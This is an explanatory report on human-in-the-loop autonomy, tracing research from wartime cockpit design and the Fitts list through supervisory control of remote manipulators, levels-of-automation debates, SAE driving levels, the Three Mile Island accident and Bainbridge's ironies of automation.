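# Human-in-the-loop autonomy and its accidents, from cockpits and control rooms to driverless cars

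## What it means to keep a person in the loop

Human-in-the-loop autonomy is the design and study of machines that act on their own while people direct them, monitor them or step in when they fail. Examples include an airliner on autopilot with two pilots in the cockpit, a nuclear power station whose crew monitors its automatic systems from a control room, and a driverless taxi that can request advice from a remote employee. Psychologists and engineers have worked on these arrangements since the Second World War and have learned much of what they know from accidents. They began with gunners and pilots, then turned to plant operators and, more recently, to car owners with no special training.

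### The loop, and where a person can stand

The loop in "human in the loop" is a control loop, and a thermostat runs one of the simplest. It measures a room's temperature, compares it with the temperature someone has set, and switches on the boiler if the room is too cold. The boiler warms the room, which raises the next reading, and eventually the thermostat switches the boiler off. Engineers use the word "feedback" for the path from an action's effect back to the measurement. Without feedback, someone would have to guess in advance how long the boiler should run, and it would run that long whatever the weather.

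An autopilot holds an aircraft at 10,000 feet by repeating a loop. A sensor measures the altitude, and a computer compares it with the selected altitude and corrects any difference by moving the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down. The aircraft climbs or sinks a little, and the sensor measures again. The pilot runs a slower loop around this one, considering weather, fuel and traffic and picking the altitude for the autopilot to hold. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, describe a control task as a sequence of decisions, each of which sets the context for the next. An uncorrected error therefore becomes part of the context for later decisions.

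Strictly speaking, a person is in the loop when the machine cannot act without them. A pilot flying by hand is in the loop, and so is a pilot using the "Zero Reader", an airborne computer that calculated how much to bank and pitch, though the pilot still had to move the controls. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951) mentioned it as a recent way to lighten the pilot's work during an instrument approach.

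A pilot who watches the autopilot fly, ready to disconnect it, is on the loop. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who studies people and autonomous machines, equates this position with supervisory control, in which a person deals with an automated system only from time to time. Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot's Limits* includes her definition and explains why the position is much easier in the air than on the road. Stephen Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, pointed out that an airline pilot whose automation fails usually has minutes to get back into the loop, with checklists and a crew to help. A driver has about one second to react to something in front of the car.

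A passenger is outside the loop, and an operator still in the seat can end up there too by losing track of what the machine is doing. Researchers use the term "out-of-the-loop problem" for cases where someone who has been watching a machine instead of doing the task steps in late and does the task badly.

Many writers use "human in the loop" far more loosely, to mean any arrangement that keeps a person involved. Christopher Wickens, one of the contributors to the article by Hancock and colleagues, applies the phrase to systems whose automation may choose and carry out nearly every action until it fails and the human has to intervene. In strict usage, that human is "on the loop". The loose sense is now established as the name of the field, and there is little point in objecting to it. But where this report discusses a particular machine below, "in the loop" means that the machine needs the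 person's input or approval to act.

### Automation and autonomy

Automation is a machine carrying out a task that a person did or could do, within limits its designers set. Autonomy is a machine's capacity to choose its own actions toward a goal, for some time, without human commands. A thermostat is fully automatic but has almost no autonomy, because its designers fixed its one response to a cold room. An autopilot can fly for hours along a route the crew entered and still choose very little. When a lorry blocks its lane, a driverless taxi works out whether to wait, go round or take another street. It has a fair amount of autonomy, but only within the area and conditions its makers built it for.

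People often use "automated" and "autonomous" interchangeably. *History and future of human-automation interaction*, by Janssen, Donker and colleagues, refers to machines that are "automated (or sometimes: autonomous)". Confusion in the car industry led SAE International to list "autonomous" as a deprecated term, together with "self-driving" and "robotic", in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the usual reference for such vocabulary. The distinction is still worth keeping because a person watching an automatic machine can in principle learn everything it will do, while a person watching an autonomous one also has to judge choices that nobody scripted.

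### Gunners, pilots and the Fitts list

The research began with military equipment that people could not work properly. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, recalls wartime cockpits, gun-aiming systems and radios with displays that operators could not read and controls that small operators could not reach. At Cambridge, psychologists studied how people steer by hand and how the movement of a control should relate to the movement of its display. In 1942 a team at Tufts College in Massachusetts began work on the Army's anti-aircraft artillery, which led to a simulator for tracking targets. Meanwhile, engineers were modelling the operator mathematically. In 1944 Arnold Tustin in Britain published a model of a person controlling a machine. It described the person with the same kind of equations as the machine, as a component that took in an error and responded with a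 correction.

In 1943 the U.S. Army asked Alphonse Chapanis, a young psychologist, why crews of P-47, B-17 and B-25 aircraft so often pulled up the wheels after landing when they meant to retract the flaps. According to Roscoe's *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (1997), Chapanis found that the two controls sat side by side and were nearly identical. Copilots of the C-47, where the controls were apart and worked differently, never made the mistake. Mechanics fixed a small rubber-tired wheel to one control and a wedge to the other, and the accidents stopped.

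Chapanis concluded that these "pilot errors" were errors of cockpit design, and Air Force psychologists looked for more such errors. According to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today’s Planes Safer* (2022), Paul Fitts and Richard Jones collected details of 460 errors in operating aircraft controls. A companion study, the U.S. Air Force's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), gathered 270 errors in reading instruments, with the stated aim of designing better instruments.

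By 1951 Fitts was at Ohio State University, editing a report for the board that planned American air navigation and traffic control. He and nine other psychologists asked which jobs in a future system should go to people and which to machines. They saw four possibilities: a fully automatic system with no human operators, automatic control with a human monitor, semi-automatic control with people performing critical functions, and human controllers with better displays and computers. To help choose, they listed six abilities in which people appeared to surpass the machines of the day and five in which the reverse appeared true.

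Fitts and his co-authors thought people were better at detecting faint signals (the eye can pick out the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night) and at perceiving patterns, such as recognizing one's own car from any angle and under any amount of dust. They also thought people were better at improvising, recalling relevant facts years later, inductive reasoning and judgment. In their view, machines were better at acting quickly, applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, deduction, calculation, and doing many things at once. Some entries rested on measurements. In one set of flight tests, experimenters blindfolded and disoriented pilots, then showed them the instrument panel. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to start moving the controls. The group admitted that other entries were little better than informed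 opinion, and added that nobody could foresee what machines might do later.

Later writers called the list MABA-MABA, short for "men are better at, machines are better at". Taken literally, it means automating whatever the machine does better and leaving the rest to the person.

A less famous passage in the same chapter matters more for what came afterwards. In it, Fitts and his colleagues advised against relying on people to monitor machines that do the work. People get bored and inattentive during long stretches of inactivity, and sometimes fall asleep. Even if an alarm gets their attention, they cannot make sensible decisions in an emergency unless they already understood the situation just before it. The group preferred to have machines monitor people, as on the railroads, where men moved the traffic and automatic equipment guarded against collisions. They called this a hypothesis that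 needed testing at work, and the foreword to their report predicted disagreement. In 1997 Roscoe called the once radical idea a cornerstone of modern system design. That is true of many warning and protection systems, but designers have also continued to ask people to watch machines.

### Why dividing a task changes it

The main objection to the list is that it treats a job as a fixed set of tasks to divide between people and machines. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, argue that automation "transforms human practice" as people adapt their skills and routines to the new machine, so the remaining work is not just the old work minus the automated tasks. Critics call the belief that the remaining work stays the same the substitution myth.

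In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) describe anaesthetic teams who received new equipment for monitoring patients on heart-lung bypass. Its standard display did not let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure, so before each operation they plugged in the cables, labelled every channel, zeroed the sensors, assigned the channels to a different window and opened that window. They came to call this the "normal" screen, although they had to rebuild it every time. A list dividing tasks between people and machines would not have included this work, because the new equipment created it. Driving assistance also changes what people do. Janssen and colleagues cite a review of research which suggests that drivers relieved of steering and speed control are more likely to take up other activities, and then respond more slowly to alerts, rather than giving their spare attention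 to the road as designers had hoped.

De Winter and Dodou (2011) defend the list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They argue that it captures the most important regularity of automation, which is that people hand a function to a machine when the machine performs it better. They treat the list as a theory that explains such decisions after the fact, not as a manual for engineers. They also note that Nehemiah Jordan, a severe early critic, accepted the facts in every version of the list as correct.

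Both positions can stand, since they answer different questions. The list explains reasonably well why a task gets automated, though some of its entries are dated. Perceiving patterns was a human strength in 1951, and a driverless car now has to do it continuously. The list covers very little of what the person's work will be like afterwards, which is what matters for safety. The 1951 report was more careful on this point than the people who turned its list into a recipe. It notes, for instance, that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose some skill in flying by hand, an early example of what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge later called the ironies of automation.

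### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an engineering association that writes standards, sorts driving automation into six levels according to what the system does and what is left to the human.

| Level | Name | Who steers and controls speed | Who must watch the road | Who must take over if something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
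| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system, one part each | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person, when the system asks or a failure is evident |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System |

From Level 3 up, the hardware and software count as an automated driving system, or ADS, because they do the whole driving task while engaged. At Levels 3 and 4, they do it only under stated conditions, such as slow traffic on certain motorways. A Level 5 system can drive in any road conditions a human driver could manage. When a Level 4 system fails or is about to leave its stated conditions, it must bring the car to a safe state, typically a stop, without relying on anyone inside.

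The human's role changes most between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road constantly and correct the system at once. The driver is therefore on the loop, with one second to react. At Level 3 the person may stop watching but must be ready to drive when the system alerts them. None of the usual labels fits this role, because the person is outside the loop but may have to re-enter it.

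Numbering the levels may mislead people into seeing them as steps on a single path. Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist, made this complaint to Scientific American in 2016 about an earlier scale from the American road-safety regulator. He said that a car that needs a standby driver may be heading in a different direction from a car that needs none. The levels also apply to features rather than whole cars, so one car can operate at Level 1 on a side street and at Level 3 in a motorway jam.

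More important for accidents, a level describes an expected role. The manufacturer sets that role through the design and the instructions to the user, so observing the car on the road cannot establish it. SAE International gives the example of someone using Level 1 cruise control who stops looking at the road. That person still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it". This definition is sensible, because a label that changed whenever attention wandered would be useless, but it leaves open whether people can fill the role. The Fitts group had already named some of what they would need, including enough activity to stay alert, an understanding of the situation from before the emergency, and skills that had not faded from disuse; they would also need time. Every accident with a machine of this kind therefore raises the questions of what the person was expected to do and whether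 a person could do it.

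## Remote manipulators, 1963–1978: how supervisory control began

Engineers devised supervisory control to work around communication delays. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and the same time to return, so a person on Earth who moves a robot arm there sees the result more than two and a half seconds later. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, put the round trip at five to six seconds for signals that passed through a relay satellite.

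Remote arms already worked well over short distances. In nuclear laboratories, an operator on the safe side of a shielding wall moved a handle, and an arm on the other side copied the movement. In this kind of control, called teleoperation, a person directly steers each movement of a distant machine, constantly watching and correcting it as people do with their own hands.

A delay upsets that kind of steering. The operator pushes, sees nothing happen and pushes further. By the time the picture shows the arm moving, the arm has gone too far. The correction also arrives late, so the arm can swing back and forth past its target. McCandlish (1967), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, saw this happen once, when a newcomer tried to steer a simulated block that responded sluggishly and 3.2 seconds late. Some engineers had supposed that a delay would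 make remote manipulation impossible.

### Move and wait

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, and his student William Ferrell tested that in experiments they began publishing in 1963. Ferrell gave people a very simple gripper, which could slide in two directions and grasp, and asked them to do small jobs that needed accuracy while they saw the results one to three seconds late. They managed it by making each move "open loop", that is, without feedback, then holding still until the picture caught up. Ferrell called this "move and wait". People did it so consistently that he could predict how long a job would take from the length of the delay, the time the same job took without delay, and the number of separate moves it needed.

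The relation is simple enough to write down. If T₀ is the time without delay, N the number of waits, d the delay and r the moment a person needs to react to each new picture, then the total time is roughly

T = T₀ + N × (d + r).

Suppose someone can put a peg in a hole in 5 seconds with no delay, but stops 12 times to look when there is a delay. With a delay of 3.5 seconds and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, each stop adds 3.8 seconds, and the job takes 5 + 12 × 3.8 = 50.6 seconds, about ten times as long. With a 6-second delay, it would take 80.6 seconds. Halving the number of stops to 6 would reduce the total with the 3.5-second delay to 27.8 seconds.

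The more precise a job is, the more often the operator must stop and wait. Ferrell measured difficulty by the logarithm of the ratio of the distance to be covered to the margin for error at the end, and found that the number of waits rose linearly with this index. Each halving of the margin therefore adds about the same number of waits.

Ferrell's gripper was rudimentary, and his rule might not hold for an arm that moved more like a human one. Black tried an arm with six degrees of freedom, enough to place a gripper anywhere within reach and turn it to any angle. He used two video recorders to delay the operator's view. The tape ran from the recording head of the first to the playback head of the second, 26.25 inches away, at 7.5 inches per second, so the operator always saw the arm as it had been 3.5 seconds before. He hid the real arm behind black drapes and masked the sound of its motors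 with white noise in the operator's earphones. In a total of 360 trials, three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg. Each task had an easier and a harder version.

All the students settled on moving and waiting, though nobody had told them about the earlier work. With the delay, the tasks took about ten times as long, and average completion time rose almost linearly with the average number of waits. The delay slowed precise work most, because lining up an object took many small moves, each followed by a wait, while carrying it across the table took only a few large ones. The size of the hole in the plate made no clear difference to the time students spent positioning the plate with a live picture, but with the delayed picture the smaller hole took significantly longer.

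While waiting, students also had to hold the handle still for 3.5 seconds at a time, and breathing alone could move it enough to spoil a fine alignment. Black recommended a brake to lock the arm during waits. Because he had switched off the force feedback, students sometimes pressed the gripper hard against the table without knowing it, and wasted several rounds of moving and waiting before they worked out why it would not slide. Black tested only three students, but Ferrell had found the same linear relationship between time and delay with a much cruder device, and McCandlish had found roughly the same with a simulated one.

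### From operator to supervisor

The signal delay between Earth and the Moon is fixed, so the term to reduce in the formula is N, the number of waits. In *Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (1967), Ferrell and Sheridan proposed putting a computer with its own sensors next to the arm and letting it make limited decisions. The person sends a goal, such as grasping a particular block. The computer closes the gripper, checks for contact, corrects the grip, and reports back when it has finished or is stuck. This creates two control loops, a fast one on the Moon and a slow one that runs through the person on Earth.

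"Supervisory control" became the general name for setting a computer goals and leaving the moment-to-moment control to it, much as a pilot picks an altitude for the autopilot to hold. McCandlish, who worked in the same MIT laboratory, described the human as changing from an "operator" to a "supervisor". He expected this to take some effort, because supervisor and machine would need a common language and the supervisor would have to organise his thoughts to fit it.

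He tried the idea on a PDP-1, an early computer with a display screen. The subject used two knobs to set the speed of a pair of fingers drawn on the screen, and had to grasp a block with the fingers, carry it to a narrow hole and set it inside. Three automatic routines could take over the delicate parts. One gripped and lifted the block, another lowered it and searched for the hole, and the third set it down and let go. The subject decided when to call each routine and could switch it off at any time.

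Two people did the task with a delay of 12.8 seconds. One needed about 30 commands by hand and about 20 with all three routines, and the other needed 24 and 16. Neither finished faster with the routines. The first took about 210 seconds either way, and the second slowed from 230 seconds to 286. With no delay, both took roughly 50% longer with the routines, which irritated them.

Ferrell reasoned that the routines should save time by cutting out waits. The operators still waited, though under visibly less strain, and they wanted an occasional picture while a routine ran to check that it was doing what they intended. At first they also thought automation had left them with nothing to do but press switches, when they still had to estimate distances and durations before handing over control. An experiment with two subjects and a flat, simulated block cannot settle much, but it is a remarkably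 early record of people who found automation easier to work with, gained little speed from it and kept checking on it.

By the end of the 1970s Sheridan's laboratory had a real arm under supervisory control. Brooks and Sheridan's *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* describes this system, SUPERMAN, which left the unpredictable parts of a task to the operator and gave the well-defined parts to the computer. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed the gripper on the nut and pressed a button. The computer gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the resistance exceeded a set force, the nut was still on its thread, so the computer moved the arm back, let go and repeated the half turn. If the nut came away freely, the computer stopped and returned control to the operator. The computer stored the movements relative to the starting point, so the same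 program worked on a nut in any position. The operator could interrupt the program by pulling on the control stick.

### Ten levels for a single decision

SUPERMAN was part of a research programme on undersea vehicles. Divers were reaching the limits of depth and safety, and engineers could not yet build a robot that could finish underwater jobs alone. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed what people knew about controlling undersea vehicles, from sensors and propulsion to programming languages and the performance of human operators. The 188-page report is now remembered mainly for one table.

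At the time, people tended to describe a system as either automated or not. The table listed ten arrangements for a single decision step, ranging from one extreme to the other. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens condensed it in 2000, and most readers know their shorter version. The comparison below paraphrases both.

| Level | The 1978 table | The short version of 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human does everything up to handing the decision to the computer to carry out | Computer gives no help |
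| 2 | Computer helps by working out the options | Computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Computer works out options and suggests one, which the human may ignore | Computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Computer selects an action, and the human may or may not do it | Computer suggests one option |
| 5 | Computer selects an action and does it if the human approves | Computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
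| 6 | Computer selects an action and tells the human in plenty of time to stop it | Computer gives the human a limited time to veto |
| 7 | Computer does the whole job and must tell the human what it did | Computer acts, then must inform the human |
| 8 | Computer does the whole job and tells the human only if asked | Computer informs the human only if asked |
| 9 | Computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the human | Computer informs the human only if it decides to |
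| 10 | Computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the human | Computer decides everything and ignores the human |

The original table ran to three pages because it had more columns. Next to each description, Sheridan and Verplank listed the human's functions and the computer's functions separately, using a handful of verbs (requests, gets, selects, approves, starts, tells). These columns showed what passed between the human and the computer, and in what order. At Level 5, for instance, the computer gets the options and selects one, then starts the action only if the human approves.

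The short version dropped those columns and changed the lowest level. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations*, a 2019 case study in information extraction, describes the lowest levels of the 1978 scheme as a human carrying out the whole process until the computer takes over to implement the decision. This made sense for a remote arm, which cannot move without a computer or at least a cable. In the 2000 version, the computer does nothing at Level 1. A table about ways to share one decision now looked like a scale from no automation to full automation, and later readers applied it to whole vehicles and weapons.

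Those readers share some of the blame, because *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) did not present the ten levels on their own. The paper was meant to provide an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divided the work into four functions, each of which could have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. An undersea robot might clean up its sonar picture with no human involvement but still need permission to cut a cable.

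Sheridan's group had also distinguished between sharing control and trading it, but neither version includes this distinction. A person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade it when one hands the task to the other. Two systems at the same level can differ in this respect, which matters a good deal to someone who has to take over quickly.

### The dispute over levels

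By the 2010s, critics wanted to abandon levels altogether. One complaint was that autonomy has more than one dimension. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw and colleagues, 2013) lists as its first myth that autonomy is a single dimension, and as its second that levels are useful for planning future systems. The paper separates self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to do something without help, from self-directedness, its freedom to decide what to do. It is hard to see how a single number could describe both. A robot vacuum cleaner that picks its own route and then gets stuck under the sofa has plenty of freedom but too little ability. A planetary rover could be very capable and still wait for orders every morning.

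The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to a different assumption, that more automation must mean less human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) he calls the ten levels "mind-limiting" and puts automation and human control on separate axes, so that a designer can aim for a high degree of both. A digital camera, for example, focuses and sets the exposure by itself, but the photographer still chooses the picture and can override either setting.

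The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the department stop defining levels of autonomy. The board thought the levels focused designers on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator worked together to get a job done.

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich proposed a replacement in *Tomorrow's Human–Machine Design Tools* (2017), building on a method they call coactive design. The designer breaks a job into small parts and asks, for each part, whether the machine can do it alone, whether it can do it reliably, and whether a person could help. The designer then asks the same questions with the person doing the work and the machine helping. Wherever one party might depend on the other, the design has to let each see what the other is doing and what state it is in (observability),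 anticipate the other well enough to plan around it (predictability), and influence what the other does (directability).

McCandlish's small simulation shows why someone might want to be able to observe, predict and direct an automated system. His operators asked for pictures while a routine was running so that they could observe it. In an early version, the block sometimes drifted a long way out of position before a routine stopped it, so its behaviour was hard to predict. The operators could also switch a routine off, which gave them some control over it. Describing the system as Level 5 or Level 7 would leave out all of these details.

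Levels also have defenders, who argue mainly that levels are simple and that experiments can compare them. Mica Endsley and David Kaber made such a comparison in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), in which people performed a simulated control task under different divisions of labour with a computer. People did best when the computer carried out the actions, as long as everything worked, but they recovered less well when the automation failed. Having the computer choose among options lowered their workload and improved their situation awareness but hardly improved performance. Performance was significantly worse when human and computer generated the options together than when either did so alone.

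Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 such experiments in 2014. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also reduced awareness and worsened performance after a failure. These losses grew most sharply when the machine went from presenting information to choosing the action. Designers can use this finding, which required some way to rank the systems.

Even so, the critics have the better case about design. Endsley and Kaber's own results depended on which part of the task the computer took over, and the joint arrangement, which a scale of levels would place in the middle, did worse than those on either side of it. Levels work as labels for experimental conditions, but they give a designer little help in choosing what to build, and Sheridan and Verplank had not meant their table as a design guide. Coactive design takes far more work, however, and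 doesn't produce a single number that a purchasing officer or regulator could write into a rule, which probably explains much of why levels are still used.

The car industry still uses levels of automation, and Shneiderman complains that SAE International's six levels repeat the 1978 table's unnecessary trade-off between human control and automation. Sheridan and Verplank's table described a single decision, while SAE's levels divide up the whole job of driving. Little remains of the table's exchanges between person and computer except the Level 3 car's request that the person take over.

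In *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020), Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe, who study technology and society, object that SAE's scale presents progress as a climb towards a car that needs nobody, and that it leaves out the people, roads and rules on which any such car depends. SAE could correctly reply that the standard only classifies who does the driving. But a driverless taxi may also need detailed maps, well-kept road markings and staff to rescue it when it stops. A Level 4 classification doesn't cover these needs, and a city deciding whether to admit the taxi will want to know about all of them.

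## Three Mile Island, 1979: a control room that misled its operators

By the 1970s nuclear power stations ran largely under supervisory control. Automatic equipment held temperatures and pressures steady, shut the reactor down when a reading went out of bounds, and started emergency pumps if cooling water ran low. The crew chose the power level, watched the panels and stepped in when they thought it necessary. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, the emergency pumps started as designed. The crew then cut them back because the instruments led them to believe that the reactor had too much water, although it was losing water fast.

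### The valve that stayed open

The reactor had two separate water circuits. In the primary circuit, pumps drove water through the reactor core and on to steam generators, where it heated the water in the secondary circuit. That water boiled, and the steam turned the turbine. The primary water was far above its normal boiling point and stayed liquid only because it was under high pressure. A tall tank called the pressurizer controlled that pressure with a cushion of steam above its water.

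Just after 4 a.m., the pumps supplying the secondary circuit stopped. The turbine shut down automatically, and pressure rose in the primary circuit because it could no longer get rid of its heat. A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny reconstructed what followed in its report of October 1979. A relief valve at the top of the pressurizer opened after three seconds, and the reactor shut down after eight. The pressure then fell, and the valve should have closed at 13 seconds, but it stuck open and steam kept escaping.

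A lamp on the control panel stayed lit while electric power held the relief valve open. When the control system cut the power, the lamp went out, and the crew concluded that the valve had closed. But the lamp showed only the command sent to the valve, and no instrument measured the valve's position.

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and nothing distinguished the urgent ones from the rest. Craig Faust, one of the operators, told the commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind. Eight minutes into the accident, the crew discovered that someone had left two valves closed on the backup water supply to the steam generators. A maintenance tag was hanging over one of the lamps that would have shown they were closed. The commission thought the closed valves did little damage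 to the reactor, but they took up the crew's attention.

Two minutes into the accident, low pressure started the emergency pumps, which forced about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the primary circuit. Within a few minutes the operators shut one pump down and cut the flow from the other to a trickle. Steam began to mix with the remaining water, and the main circulating pumps shook so badly that the crew turned off two at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41. By then the primary circuit had lost more than a third of its water. The water level soon fell below the top of the core, and the fuel, which keeps producing heat long after a reactor shuts down, began to overheat.

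A backup valve on the same pipe could have stopped the leak at any time, but the crew did not close it until 6:22, two hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve had opened. Edward Frederick, another operator, told the commission that they closed it because a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it and the crew could think of nothing else to try.

About half the core melted, but very little radiation escaped. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the roughly two million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray.

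### Why the crew cut off the water

The operators were watching the water level in the pressurizer, and it was rising. In normal operation, that level was a good guide to the amount of water in the whole primary circuit. The pressurizer was the only part that held steam, so if its level was high, the rest of the circuit had to be full.

With a hole at the top of the pressurizer, its water level was no longer a reliable guide to how much water was in the circuit. As the pressure dropped, water elsewhere in the circuit boiled, and the bubbles pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level there rose while the total amount of water fell. No gauge showed the level around the core. The NRC explains that the vessel was always full in normal operation, so nobody had seen a need for one.

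The operators' training had also taught them to fear a full pressurizer. Without its steam cushion, they would lose control of the pressure, and a surge might then damage the pipes. When they saw the level climbing, they reduced the flow of water, as they had learned to do. They had never seen the pressurizer level rise while the pressure fell, because the simulator they practised on could not reproduce that combination.

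Other instruments showed signs of the leak, but the crew could explain or overlook each of them. The pipe beyond the relief valve was hot, but it usually was, because the valves there had been leaking for some time. The tank that caught the escaping steam had its own gauges, but they were on the back of the control panel, where an operator at the main console could not see them. The crew could see the pressure falling, and the commission thought this should have alerted them, but they gave more weight to the water level.

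The crew at Three Mile Island were awake, busy and attentive, unlike the monitors Paul Fitts and his colleagues had worried about, who were bored or asleep when an emergency began. But within the first 15 seconds, when the lamp went out, the crew wrongly concluded that the valve had closed, and they interpreted later readings on that assumption.

### What the commission blamed, and a warning that went astray

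Kemeny's commission said that the operators' actions turned a minor incident into a serious accident, and that the equipment was good enough to have prevented the accident if people had left the emergency pumps running. But it traced the operators' actions to poor training, confusing procedures, a badly designed control room, and organisations that had not learned from earlier incidents. The commission wrote that with so many deficiencies, an accident like this was eventually inevitable.

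One of the earlier incidents closely resembled the Three Mile Island accident. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The pressurizer level rose, and the operators cut back the emergency water. They found the leak after about 20 minutes, and because the reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, it was not damaged.

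Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, saw what could have happened at higher power. In February 1978 he wrote a memo urging the company to tell operators not to cut the emergency water too soon. Colleagues in another department worried that his instruction might fill the pressurizer completely, and they referred the question to a third group. When the accident at Three Mile Island began 13 months after the memo, that group had not answered and the company had sent the plants no new instruction.

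This history makes it hard to blame only the four men on the night shift. *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, from the nuclear industry's trade association, NEI, attributes the accident to failed equipment and to the operators' inability to understand the reactor's condition at certain times. That is accurate, but it doesn't explain why they could not understand it. A study for the NRC's inquiry examined how far the control room, the training and the emergency procedures had caused the operators' errors. Madeleine Elish later used the accident to illustrate the "moral crumple zone", her term for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control.

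### New panels, simulators and a private police force

American regulators required plants to show operators the actual position of relief valves and how close the primary water was to boiling, and to gather the most important safety readings on one display. New emergency procedures let crews respond to symptoms, such as insufficient cooling of the core, without first diagnosing the cause. Previously, crews had to identify the kind of accident before they could find the matching instructions.

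Each plant eventually had to train its crews on a simulator that behaved like its own control room. The NRC's list of changes after the accident also includes stricter staffing rules, more reliable relief valves, improved automatic shutdown, and at least two resident inspectors at every plant.

The industry also set up its own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams visit plants, compare them with the best performers and circulate incident reports, as nobody had done with Dunn's memo. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the sociologist Joseph Rees, explains that rival companies put up with INPO because they knew after Three Mile Island that one bad plant could ruin the rest. INPO keeps its evaluations confidential, which encourages engineers to be candid but prevents the public from checking the findings.

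Both INPO and the federal inspectors missed serious damage at Davis-Besse, a plant already well known to nuclear engineers from the 1977 warning. In 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Better panels and training did not settle whether people could monitor an automatic plant well. Bainbridge (1983) examined that question in *Ironies of Automation* for chemical works, power stations and other process plants, with some examples from cockpits. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to the one expected. Designers automate because they think operators are unreliable, but she argued that automation can make operators more important and their jobs harder.

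She pointed out that designers make errors too, and that these can be a major source of trouble. Designers also automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who may end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support. For instance, a plant might run and shut down automatically but need people to start it up and handle anything abnormal.

Operators need practice to handle abnormal conditions. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may perform like a novice. Researchers later measured this loss of skill in airline pilots. Such an operator cannot easily tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. People also usually take over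 when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual, after lack of practice has reduced the skill they have.

Knowledge fades in the same way. Bainbridge compared it to a school subject that someone passed an exam in and never thought about again. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice, because people learn how a process behaves by trying things and seeing the results. Former manual operators monitored many automated plants of her day, and she reported a concern that these plants relied on skills the next generation would never acquire.

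Operators also need to know the plant's current state. In manually controlled plants, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person called suddenly to an automatic plant doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

Bainbridge thought watching was no easier. She cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Automatic alarms therefore have to detect these events, but someone still has to notice if an alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

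She considered another problem more serious. Designers install a computer because it makes certain decisions better and faster than a person, and then ask a person to check those decisions. Nobody can follow the decisions in real time, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. The crew at Three Mile Island made this kind of judgement incorrectly about the emergency pumps.

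The resulting job is boring but carries great responsibility, and it gives people little chance to acquire the skills it demands. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

### Her remedies

Many of her recommendations depend on how quickly a plant can go wrong. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should do it automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. For slower failures, responses that operators have rehearsed until they are second nature can give them time to think.

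To maintain operators' skills, she suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Where that was impossible, they needed a simulator to practice on. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence that the instructions lacked.

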